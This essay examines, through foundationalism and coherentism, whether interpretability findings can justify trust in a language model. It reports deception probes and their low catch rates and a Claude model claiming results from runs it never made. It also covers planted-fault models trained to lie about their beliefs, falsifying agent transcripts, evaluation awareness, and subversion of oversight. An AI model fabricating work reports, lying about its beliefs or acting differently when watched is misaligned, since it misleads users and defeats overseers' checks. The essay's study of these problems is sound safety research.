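# Foundations or coherence: how interpretability findings can justify trust in an AI model

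## Looking inside a model, and the regress of reasons

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model computes its outputs, by looking inside the model. The field exists because developers do not write the procedures their models follow. They design a training process, which sets billions of numerical weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

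Many researchers hope that knowledge of those mechanisms could justify trust in a model where good behaviour in tests cannot, since a model might behave well only while being tested. Whether a few such findings can justify that trust on their own depends on how justification is structured. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, has two long-standing accounts of this structure. Foundationalism is the view that all justification rests on basic beliefs, which are justified without depending on the justification of any other belief. Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by belonging to a system of beliefs that support one another.

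### A measurement and what stands behind it

Suppose a developer says that a new model is safe to deploy because a detector applied to its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, found no sign of deception. Someone asks why that result is evidence of safety. The developer answers that the detector flagged most of the lies in an earlier experiment. This supports the developer's claim only if the examples in the experiment really were lies and resemble the deception that people worry about in the new model. The developer can defend both points, but only by appealing to more beliefs.

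Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, describes a real and messier version of the case. To look for hidden intent, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes in English the model's activation at a single word. An investigator program, itself built on Claude, used the tool to search transcripts for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. In one coding session, the model wrote that its second strategy won decisively in its runs, although it could not run anything. The tool's description of that passage included the words "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic listed the case under "fabrication awareness", one of ten patterns it reported, and judged that none of them indicated a significant misalignment concern.

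That judgment depends on several assumptions. The English descriptions have to be accurate, and the Claude-based investigator has to have noticed the passages that matter. The findings also have to carry over to the finished model, since all the activations came from an early snapshot. And the transcripts were ones that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they leave out whatever the monitoring missed. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem, writing that its alignment assessment is only valuable if it reliably indicates how the model will behave, and that outside evaluators, rather than its own evaluations, caught several recent incidents.

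Other claims rest on assessments like this one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which dates from August and concerns earlier models, uses the company's alignment assessment in one step of its argument, to conclude that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely. An earlier Anthropic risk report supported the assessment with a further claim that the model could not undermine it, and cited interpretability investigations as part of the evidence for that claim. Confidence in the model therefore depends on the assessment, which depends on the claim that the model cannot fool it. That claim depends partly on measurements of the model's internals, which need support of their own.

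### The regress argument

Philosophers have known this pattern since Aristotle. The regress argument turns it into a case for foundationalism, and in the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* it runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who believes P on the basis of E has justification for P only if they have justification for E.
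2. If E rests on a further belief, that belief needs justification too, and so does whatever lies behind it.
3. Such a chain can go only three ways. It stops at a belief that has justification without drawing on that of another, it circles back to a belief already in the chain, or it never ends.
4. A circle gives no justification, because a belief cannot serve as a premise in its own support.
5. An endless chain gives none either, because finite beings cannot complete an infinitely long piece of reasoning.
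6. Some beliefs do have justification.
7. So every belief that has justification is either basic or traces back to basic beliefs.

Premise 1 rules out a chain that stops at a hunch. Premise 6 is easy to overlook, but without it the argument shows only that justification must have foundations if there is any. A radical sceptic could accept that and conclude that nobody has justification for anything.

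Coherentists deny that justification passes along a chain from one belief to the next. They hold that beliefs can support one another without any of them having to be secured first. A detector's score, an experiment on the model's internals and a clean record in use could each gain support from fitting with the others. Infinitists, the best known of whom is Peter Klein, reject premise 5 and accept an endless supply of reasons, provided that a person could always produce the next one. That may be plausible for arithmetic, where anyone can go on believing that 3 is greater than 1, that 4 is greater than 1 and so on, but a laboratory has no endless supply of checks on a model.

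A stronger first premise makes the argument harder to answer. Someone who predicts an early death from a short line on a person's palm may be right about the line but has no reason to think that palm lines are related to length of life. Cases like this lead some philosophers to add a second condition, that a person who believes P on the basis of E must also have justification for believing that E makes P probable. Each step of the chain then needs two supports, and each belief that some evidence makes a conclusion probable starts its own regress. The developer with the quiet detector will have the most difficulty with this second condition, because anyone can check that the score stayed low, but it takes much more work to defend the belief that a low score makes honesty probable.

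Critics reply that the extra condition is too demanding. They argue that it rests on confusing having justification for P with having justification for the belief that one has it, and that people need the second only when someone challenges them. This may well be right about ordinary knowledge, but it helps a developer very little, because regulators, customers and the developer's own staff can challenge a decision to deploy a powerful model from the start. The answer "the score does track deception, though we can't say why we think so" would satisfy none of them.

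### Trust, reliance and the feeling of confidence

Philosophers who write about trust usually distinguish it from mere reliance. In 1986, Annette Baier distinguished the two by whether a failure would be a betrayal. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Katherine Hawley proposed in 2014 that trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it.

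By either standard, it is doubtful that anyone can trust a language model in the full sense, since that would require it to have goodwill or commitments. People can decide whether to deploy a model without settling that question. They need justified confidence in some statement about the model's conduct, and enough of it to act on in a stated range of uses. Interpretability might supply "trust" in this weaker sense, which is still more than reliance. A climber with only one rope relies on it even if it is frayed, but relying on it gives the climber no reason to think it will hold.

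Justification also differs from feeling sure. Months of pleasant use can make people more confident in a model without giving them more evidence, and they would feel just as confident in a model that hid its faults well. A company might also have excellent evidence that its model is safe but release it only because a competitor has just released one. Epistemologists would say that the company has evidence for the belief but does not base the belief on it. The regress argument concerns the evidence, whether or not anyone relies on it.

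### How researchers look inside

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of activations, often thousands of numbers long. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods for studying these numbers into observation, which leaves the model unchanged, and intervention, which changes something inside the model or its input to see what effect it has.

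A *linear probe* is an observational method. To test whether a layer carries information about truth, researchers might feed the model a thousand statements, half true ("Paris is in France") and half false ("Paris is in Japan"), and record the activation vector $h$ at the end of each. They then fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for true statements and low for false ones, and test the probe on new statements. Success is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes for deception on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions. Their probes reached an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 on kinds of strategic deception absent from the training data, according to *The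 Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). Because a probe finds a correlation, a high AUROC shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

*Activation patching* tests for use. Researchers run a model on "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to", which it completes with "Mary", and then on the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to", which it completes with "John". They copy the activations of one component from the first run into the second and watch the output. With $d$ for the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", the component's effect is

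$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{second}}}{d_{\text{first}} - d_{\text{second}}}.$$

If $d$ is 3 in the first run and −3 in the second, and patching a component brings it up to 0, that component restores half of the difference. In *ablation*, a cruder method, researchers replace a component's output with zero, or with its average over many other texts, and measure how much worse the model does. If "Mary" loses most of its lead, the component mattered for this sentence.

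With tools like these, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced in 2022 how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had released in 2019, handles the sentence about Mary and John. They identified a *circuit*, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define as a minimal part of the network's graph of connections that is responsible for a given task. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John" at the end of the sentence, and a third group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. The circuit also contains backup heads, which take over much of the copying when researchers ablate the heads that normally do it, so a small effect under ablation is weak evidence that a component was idle. Models are now much larger,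 but few results show a worked-out mechanism as clearly.

Patching and ablation act on parts of a network, and single neurons make poor parts because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, small network that researchers train to split activations into cleaner components, called features. It turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list $f$ of feature strengths, then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from that list. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many features active at once, so that only a few are active on each text. Researchers then collect the texts on which a feature is strongest. If nearly all of them mention the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers call the feature the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *White-Box Interpretability*,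 an outside summary of how Anthropic examined its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists features named "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

*Steering* shifts a model's activations along such a direction while the model runs. In the simplest form, researchers add a multiple of a chosen vector $v$ to the activations $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$, and observe the output. In 2024 Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature of one of its Claude models far above its normal strength. The model brought up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions, and when asked about its physical form it described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes about the bridge, but weaker evidence about what the feature does at the strengths it reaches in ordinary use.

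### Readings, labels and safety claims

Drawing a conclusion about safety from any of these results takes several steps, which are easy to overlook. A *reading* is a value that researchers measure in a model: an activation, a weight, a probe's score, or the change in output after an intervention. A *label* is what they say the reading means, for example "this direction represents deception". A *safety claim* is a general statement about the model's conduct on which trust rests, for example "this model has no hidden objective". Sharkey and colleagues similarly divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing what its parts do, and validating the descriptions. They treat the descriptions as hypotheses, which is the right way to treat labels.

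The data used to fit a probe can support two labels equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives an example. Researchers often fit a "truth" probe on contexts in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully. The true answer in these contexts is always also the answer the task prescribes, so the data support "this probe tracks truth" and "this probe tracks the prescribed answer" equally. The probe could therefore track the prescribed answer accurately and still be mislabeled as a truth probe, and collecting more examples of the same kind would not reveal the error.

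Readings and labels are harder to keep apart with natural language autoencoders, because the output is already in English. The fact that the tool produced the words "never actually ran it in the session" is a reading, but the claim that the model internally represented the test run as invented is a label, and it depends on the tool describing activations correctly.

A label can also suggest that a finding is about one model's internals when it is about another's. For *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, researchers replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A linear probe on GLM's activations separated runs in which Gemini had falsified something from neutral ones with an AUROC of 0.979. This shows that GLM's activations carry a signal associated with falsification in the text it processes, but it is not evidence about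 what happened inside Gemini.

The same probe shows that a good label can fall far short of a safety claim. With the alarm threshold set so that 1% of neutral turns trigger it falsely, the probe caught 18.9% of the falsifying runs. At a 2% false-alarm rate it caught 56.8%. At the stricter setting, about four in five falsifying runs would have raised no alarm, so the absence of an alarm would have given a developer very little evidence of honesty, despite an AUROC close to 1. The type of deception also matters. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general-purpose probe improved only slightly on earlier ones (by 0.032 in area under the curve), while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved results by 0.108. They advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception they fear and to match their probes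 to those.

Safety claims are broader than anything a probe measures. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's alignment and control mechanisms. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests suggest the model has no propensity for it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred. Claims about what a model "never" did or what monitors "would" detect cover cases that nobody has measured, so even a correct label can support one of these claims only in combination with other beliefs.

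Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is under test, shows what happens when those other beliefs are missing. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model rated each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts tied this awareness to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, the audit is too optimistic. But in two of the ten patterns that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1, the readouts indicated that the model thought its environment was fake, and it still failed the test. If that belief caused the failure,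 the audit made the model look worse than it would be in real use.

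## What a basic belief is, and which findings could be one

A foundationalist who wants interpretability to justify trust in a model needs at least one basic belief about that model, where the demand for reasons can stop. A basic belief has *immediate*, or non-inferential, justification, which does not rest on justification for any other belief. Someone with a headache has this kind of justification for believing that their head hurts, since they don't infer it from anything else. *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (Pryor, 2000) illustrates the other kind, mediate justification, with a driver who believes that the tank is empty because the gauge reads "E". The driver's belief rests on the reading and on background knowledge about cars.

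This definition excludes other justified beliefs as the source of a basic belief's justification, but leaves open what the source is. Alston (1983), in *What's Wrong with Immediate Knowledge?*, lists several candidates, including experience of the thing itself, simply understanding the proposition, and the belief's having been formed through normal perception. An objection to one of these is therefore not an objection to basic beliefs in general.

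### What "basic" does not mean

A basic belief need not be certain, because "basic" describes where a belief's justification comes from, and that source can be weak. People usually know why they did something without looking for evidence, as Pryor observes, but a person who had two motives can be wrong about which one they acted on. Alvin Plantinga complains in *Coherentism* that many criticisms of foundationalism fail because the critics assume a basic belief must be certain, immune to revision, or firmer than any other.

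A belief can be basic without being self-evident. Philosophers call a proposition self-evident if understanding it is enough to justify believing it, as with 1 = 1. "There is a light ahead" is not self-evident, since a person in a dark room can understand it and have no reason to believe it. It may still be basic for someone who sees the light.

A belief can also form quickly without being basic. A driver may glance at the gauge and believe, without conscious reasoning, that the tank is empty, but the justification still depends on the gauge. So nobody can show that a belief about a model is basic by reporting that it came to them instantly.

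Finally, a person may need a good deal of other knowledge to have a basic belief. A child who has never learned that 1 + 1 = 2 will not learn that 2 + 3 = 5, and nobody can believe that a probe printed 0.93 without knowing what decimals and probes are. Alston argues that this knowledge is a condition for forming the belief, not part of its justification, just as people need vocal cords to make a spoken request but vocal cords don't justify the request. A basic belief can also have extra support. If an engineer reads a score off the screen and then finds the same score in a log file, the belief can still be basic, provided that it would have been justified without the log.

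### Classical and modest foundations

Classical foundationalism is the view that all justification rests on basic beliefs that are certain or cannot be mistaken. Its best-known proponent, René Descartes, wanted to build knowledge on truths he could not doubt. In one precise version of the requirement, a belief is infallible if holding it entails that it is true. "I exist" meets this definition, but so does every belief in a necessary truth, however poorly the believer understands it. Someone who correctly guesses that an enormous number is prime could not have held that belief falsely, but they have no justification for it.

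In a better version, the guarantee comes from the grounds for the belief. Bertrand Russell held that people are directly aware of certain facts, such as their own pain, and called this relation *acquaintance*. If acquaintance with a pain is part of someone's justification for believing that they are in pain, they cannot have that justification without being in pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some acquaintance theorists also require the person to be aware of the fit between the thought and the fact, because someone might be acquainted with an exact shade and still only be guessing that it is fuchsia.

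Few beliefs meet standards like these. According to Plantinga, the classical foundationalists of the modern period accepted only self-evident propositions and suitable beliefs about one's own experience as proper foundations. They excluded both "there is a tree in front of me" and "I had breakfast this morning."

Modest foundationalism is the view that all justification rests on basic beliefs, which may be fallible and can be overturned. Alston (1976), in *Has Foundationalism Been Refuted?*, set out the weakest version that he thought deserved the name. Every inferred belief stands at the base of a branching tree, and each branch ends in a belief with immediate justification. If someone later refutes one of these endpoints, it drops out, along with the beliefs that essentially depended on it. Alston also denied that people must be able to prove that their foundations are sound. Someone can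 be justified in believing that they feel depressed without being able to prove it to anyone.

Pryor proposes perception as such a foundation. When it looks to someone as if there is a hand in front of them, that appearance gives them justification for believing that there is one, and they do not first have to rule out that an evil demon is deceiving them. This justification is *prima facie*, meaning that it holds unless there is a defeater, which is new information that removes or weakens it. A defeater might be evidence that there is no hand, that the person's senses are malfunctioning, that nobody could tell by looking in these conditions, or that something else explains the appearance.

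A belief based on experience is basic only if it is limited to what the experience itself presents. People recognize a policeman partly by seeing a figure in a blue coat and partly by knowing how the police dress, so the belief about the policeman is not basic, even if the belief about the figure is.

Critics object that this makes justification too easy to come by. Fear also represents the world as being a certain way, but a fear of ghosts is no reason to believe in them. Defenders reply that perceptual experience has a distinctive force, which makes us feel that we can just tell that things are so. Some philosophers find this obscure. Reliabilists instead judge whether a belief is justified by how often the way it was formed leads to true beliefs.

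### The rule for everything else

Beliefs that are not basic need support from others. The two conditions that came up with the regress argument together make up the *principle of inferential justification*. To be justified in believing P on the basis of E, a person must be

1. justified in believing E, and
2. justified in believing that E makes P probable.

In *Foundationalism*, Fumerton sums up the first requirement as "garbage in; garbage out". The second is more controversial, and some philosophers replace it with a weaker condition, that the person can somehow see the connection between E and P without holding a justified belief about it. Pryor's allies tend to drop the second requirement, but a developer who answers to regulators still has to meet it.

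### From a printed number to a deployed model

Suppose that researchers have fitted a truth probe to a language model. Write $\tilde{h}$ for the model's activations at the end of a statement, minus their average over the training statements. A common type of probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \tilde{h}}},$$

where the vector $w$ is the direction that the researchers hope corresponds to truth. For "The city of Paris is in France", $w \cdot \tilde{h}$ comes to 2.59, so the probe prints 0.93. Five claims lead from this number to a decision, like the rungs of a ladder:

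1. The probe printed 0.93 on this input.
2. This direction separates true from false statements in the test set.
3. The direction represents truth.
4. The model does not deceive.
5. The developer may deploy the model.

**The printed score.** A classical foundationalist would not accept the first claim as basic, because the engineer could be misreading the screen or dreaming. They could accept at most that the engineer seems to see "0.93". A modest foundationalist can accept as basic that the screen shows 0.93, although Wilfrid Sellars and Laurence BonJour would dispute even that. The full claim also specifies which program produced the number and from which text. An engineer who just started the program has excellent grounds for believing this, but those grounds include other beliefs, so strictly speaking even the first claim is only partly basic.

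The claim that a direction separates true statements from false ones in a test set summarises many readings. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used 1,594 simple statements about cities and held back 478 of them for testing. To be justified in believing that a direction separates these 478, a person needs justification for each score and for each fact about which city is in which country. They also need to believe that the test statements stayed out of the training data and that the software computed the overall result correctly. A classical foundationalist would reject the claim as a foundation for the same reasons as before, and also because nobody can hold all the scores in mind at once without relying on memory or records. A modest foundationalist would call the claim inferred, though the inference is little more than counting.

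Establishing the correct answers is often harder than it is for geography questions. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had a Claude model remove trivia questions with incorrect answers or more than one right answer. Any separation that a probe achieves on the remaining questions depends partly on another language model's judgment.

The principle's second requirement is hard to meet for the label "the direction represents truth". Separating true from false statements in the test set makes the label probable only if nothing else that correlates with truth in that set could have produced the separation.

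In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported truth directions that carried over from one set of statements to another. Surface wording is an obvious possible explanation, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a decoder that has access only to the words. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the decoder scored 0.50, no better than chance, on negated statements about Spanish and English vocabulary. The probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of Llama 2, which is good evidence that surface wording does not explain the transfer. The probes did much worse when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. Their accuracy was 0.07 on the smaller model, which means they labeled almost every statement backwards, and 0.55 on the larger one.

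Poulis and colleagues found a similar reversal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. These early probes had mostly picked up a direction whose meaning reverses when the sentence contains "not". Researchers who tested only plain statements would have mislabelled these probes despite seeing almost flawless results.

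Probes from the middle layers handled negation but did poorly on counting. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations did carry information about whether those statements were true, but along a different direction. Poulis and colleagues tested models with at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may have a more general truth direction. Still, neither kind of foundationalist could treat the label as basic. A modest foundationalist can accept it as an inference, limited to the kinds of statement that researchers have tested. Even then, the word "represents" suggests that the model uses the direction, and researchers would need to intervene on the model to establish that.

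Suppose the label is right and the probe reveals whether the model treats a statement as true. To support the safety claim that the model does not deceive, researchers must also believe that the model treats its own lies as false, and that the probe still works on lies that come from training rather than from a prompt. They must also believe that the model does not mislead people with carefully chosen true statements, and that the conversations they checked resemble the ones the model will have in use.

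Cooney and colleagues studied lying that comes from training. They used planted-fault tests, which are trials on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. They trained 13 such models from two versions of Qwen, and some of these learned to assume that the user is a woman and to deny doing so. When one was asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, then answered that it had no information.

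A probe based on the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that came from prompts, but only 0.52 on models trained to lie. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so 0.5 is chance.) A new probe, which reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The older probe's AUROC fell less than its balanced accuracy, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was that the threshold for flagging a lie did not carry over. The older probe also did badly when prompts alone produced the hidden beliefs about gender, so training alone cannot explain its failures.

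Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope, which remains plausible, is that detectors will be useful among other auditing tools. The strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues judge the strong hope to be well out of reach for current methods. They also point out that the testing is circular, because researchers must establish what a test model believes before they can know it is lying, and that is already a form of lie detection. The tests can therefore include only lies that somebody could expose in at least one setting, and may miss the lies that matter most.

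Neither a classical nor a modest foundationalist would treat the belief that the developer may deploy the model as basic. Whether the developer may deploy it depends on the model, but also on what people will use it for, which safeguards surround it, how much harm a failure would do and how much good the model would do otherwise. A company could reasonably let a model of doubtful honesty sort holiday photographs but refuse to connect even a slightly doubtful one to a power grid. Some people may regard a general moral principle as self-evident, but they would still have to infer that this model, in this use, satisfies it.

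### Security against content

The claims that need the least support are about numbers on a screen, but a regulator cares about how the model behaves. Classical foundationalism has always had this difficulty. Some of its defenders have offered "I am experiencing this" as a belief that cannot be false, and critics reply that it leaves out what sort of experience the person is having. Descartes seems to have thought that only deduction could justify further beliefs from the foundations, but deduction only draws out what the premises already contain, so we can't deduce that a model is honest from a reading of 0.93.

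Some invented numbers show why a more secure starting point would not help much. Let $C_1$ to $C_4$ be the first four claims. The probability that all of them are true is

$$P(C_1)\,P(C_2 \mid C_1)\,P(C_3 \mid C_1, C_2)\,P(C_4 \mid C_1, C_2, C_3).$$

If the four factors are 0.999, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7, the product is about 0.531. Making the printed score certain raises it only to 0.532, while raising the last factor from 0.7 to 0.9 raises it to 0.68. The product is a lower bound on the probability that the model is honest, because the model could be honest even if one of the lower claims were false. Any confidence above that bound has to come from outside this chain of reasoning.

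The same trade-off affects circuits. In GPT-2 small's circuit for "Mary and John", researchers can compute where attention head 9.9 attends, but calling it a "name-mover head" is an interpretation, as the project site Mechanistic Validity points out. The site recommends an explicit rule for which measurements a head must show before anyone uses the term. Such a rule would make the label more secure, but partly because the label would mean less. If "name mover" means only "has these measurements", the label leaves open whether the head moves names in sentences nobody has measured. Formal proofs may avoid this trade-off, because one proof can cover a whole range of inputs.

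A modest foundationalist can try to improve this trade-off by arguing that more of the findings on the ladder are basic than it seems. Two promising examples to draw on are instruments that people rely on without checking and experts who can recognise things that others have to work out.

### Software the reader did not write

Almost nobody who reads a probe's score has checked all the code behind it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that set the alarm threshold. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The error would not affect the AUROC figures for the same probes, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold.

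Everyone who read "96%" read it correctly. Was their belief that the probe caught 96% of deceptive responses a basic belief that was later defeated, or was it an inference from the start?

Pryor's treatment of perception offers some support for calling a finding obtained through software basic. Sunglasses affect what a person sees, but they aren't part of the justification for what the person believes about the street. Perhaps software sits between the observer and the world in the same way, and people may rely on it until something goes wrong.

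The comparison fails because a person in sunglasses sees the street, while a person at a terminal sees a numeral. That person can learn something about a probe from the numeral only if they have reason to believe that the program connects the two. The driver with the petrol gauge is in the same position. The belief that the screen showed 96% remained after the correction, but the belief about the detection rate did not. If the belief about the detection rate was an inference, the correction removed the support for its second step, the belief that this printout makes this detection rate probable.

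Any safety argument that depended on the detection rate has to be redone, whether the rate was a fallible foundation or a weak inference. The distinction matters for what readers needed before they relied on the rate. If the belief was basic, they were entitled to it until somebody found the discrepancy, but if it was inferred, they needed some reason to believe that the code was sound, such as an independent replication.

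### Seeing a circuit at a glance

A researcher who has studied thousands of attention patterns might look at a new one, say at once that the head is a name mover, and usually be right. Pryor allows that training can change what people perceive, so that someone might come to see a painting as expressionist without working it out from the brushwork. If that can happen with paintings, then "this is a name mover" could be a basic belief for the researcher, even though everyone else has to infer it.

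In *Forming Impressions* (2020), Elijah Chudnoff describes two ways an expert's experience can be better than a novice's. Training may make the expert aware of something the novice misses, much as sharper eyesight would, which gives the expert immediate justification. Or training may let past experience shape present experience. A birdwatcher sees a bird with a black head and a broken white ring around the eye, and judges that it is an American robin. She does not infer this, and may never have formed a belief about what robins' eyes look like, but her justification comes partly from the robins she has seen before. Chudnoff calls this justification mediate but non-inferential, a combination many philosophers overlook because they treat "basic" and "not inferred" as the same.

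The interpretability researcher probably resembles the birdwatcher. She sees a plot in which the last word's row has a bright square under "Mary". She learned from earlier experiments that such attention heads copy names. If those experiments were misleading, her judgment would be in doubt however immediate it felt, so it does not count as basic on Pryor's definition.

A researcher's hopes might also affect what she sees. Philosophers discuss the case of Jill, who fears that Jack is angry with her and, because of this fear, sees anger in his face. Many of them doubt that her experience gives her a good reason to think he is angry. Similarly, a researcher who has spent a year looking for name movers might see one because she hopes to.

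Training lets radiologists detect abnormalities at a glance. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, Kundel and Nodine found that experienced radiologists noticed more than 70% of abnormalities in X-rays shown for a fifth of a second. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, untrained viewers did no better than chance on mammograms, even with unlimited time. A modest foundationalist can fairly argue that experts sometimes have justification they could not put into words, and that interpretability researchers might acquire such justification too.

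However, the training depends on known answers. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, gave fifteen novices nine practice sessions in which the only feedback was the correct category of each image. Twelve improved on every category. Doctors can provide this feedback because they eventually find out which patients had cancer. Interpretability researchers have known answers for planted faults, but as Cooney and colleagues note, they have no real examples of the highly capable misaligned models they most want to recognise.

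Experts' quick impressions can also be inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images twice, after seeing each for half a second. None reached 0.75, the threshold for good consistency on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between different radiologists was only 0.31. If two interpretability experts disagreed this often about what they could simply see, each would have a defeater for their own impression, and they would need a slower method to settle the matter.

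Even perfect perception would not be enough to justify an expert in believing the safety claim. Chudnoff observes that when a dog stands behind a post, people's experience represents the hidden middle of the dog as having a certain shape and colour, but does not make them aware of the middle in the way it makes them aware of the head and tail. Any justification they have for their beliefs about the middle comes partly from elsewhere. The claim "This model does not deceive" is mostly about conversations that have not happened yet, and no training could let an expert see those in a plot of today's activations.

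## Proofs and certified experiments as the most secure findings

Two kinds of interpretability result come with an explicit guarantee. A mathematical proof can establish a model's minimum accuracy. A *certificate* is a statistical test of a claim about a model's mechanism, designed so that researchers will rarely assert the claim if it is false. These results are the most promising candidates for basic beliefs above the bare readings, if a foundationalist can find any there.

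### Turning a mechanism into a guarantee

The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input and count the right answers. The record of that computation is a proof, but for most models it would be impossibly long. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed that understanding a model's mechanism can shorten the proof. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could compare their shorter proofs with the exact accuracy.

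They first worked out the mechanism. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number 1 smaller, and copies the number with the most weight to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

To turn this into a proof, the researchers designed a calculation on a model's weights and argued mathematically that its result can never exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. They then ran the calculation on a particular model $M$. If the result is $b$, they have proved that

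$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[f(l, M(t))] \ge b,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution over inputs $t$ with correct answers $l$, and $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Researchers can use the mechanism to find shortcuts for the calculation. In one proof, Gross and colleagues showed that the model must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers. To cover "50, 12, 31, 7", for example, they checked inputs such as "50, 12, 12, 7" and "50, 31, 31, 7". Where the check failed, they counted the model as wrong. This proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3% and took about $2^{25}$ arithmetic operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force. They tried 102 proof strategies. Those that relied on more of the mechanism needed only about $2^{21}$ operations, but one of the better ones guaranteed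 just 70.2% accuracy, and some guaranteed almost nothing.

The guarantee holds even if the researchers have misunderstood the mechanism. The inequality is true for all weights, so a mistaken account produces a low $b$ but leaves the theorem true. With a probe, by contrast, a conclusion drawn from a wrong label is unsupported.

The main obstacle is leftover error. Any account of a mechanism treats some small parts of the computation as noise, and a proof has to assume that these parts combine in the most harmful way. In these models, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. Gross and colleagues could replace the product with a much simpler matrix and lose little. But when they simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation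 of why small errors don't build up in a network.

This problem gets worse in deeper models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how researchers could in principle build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds features across several layers. Each layer's error bound includes the previous layer's bound, multiplied by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two activations. If every layer could double a difference, thirty layers would multiply the bound on an early error by about a billion.

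### Circuits with a proof attached

Later researchers have also proved a narrower claim, that a circuit behaves like the network it comes from. Researchers usually check this by comparing the two on a sample of inputs, which doesn't show what happens on untested inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region violates a stated condition. They gave the verifier the full network and a copy with everything outside the circuit set to zero. The condition was that the two outputs stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of each other for every input in a small neighbourhood of the chosen images.

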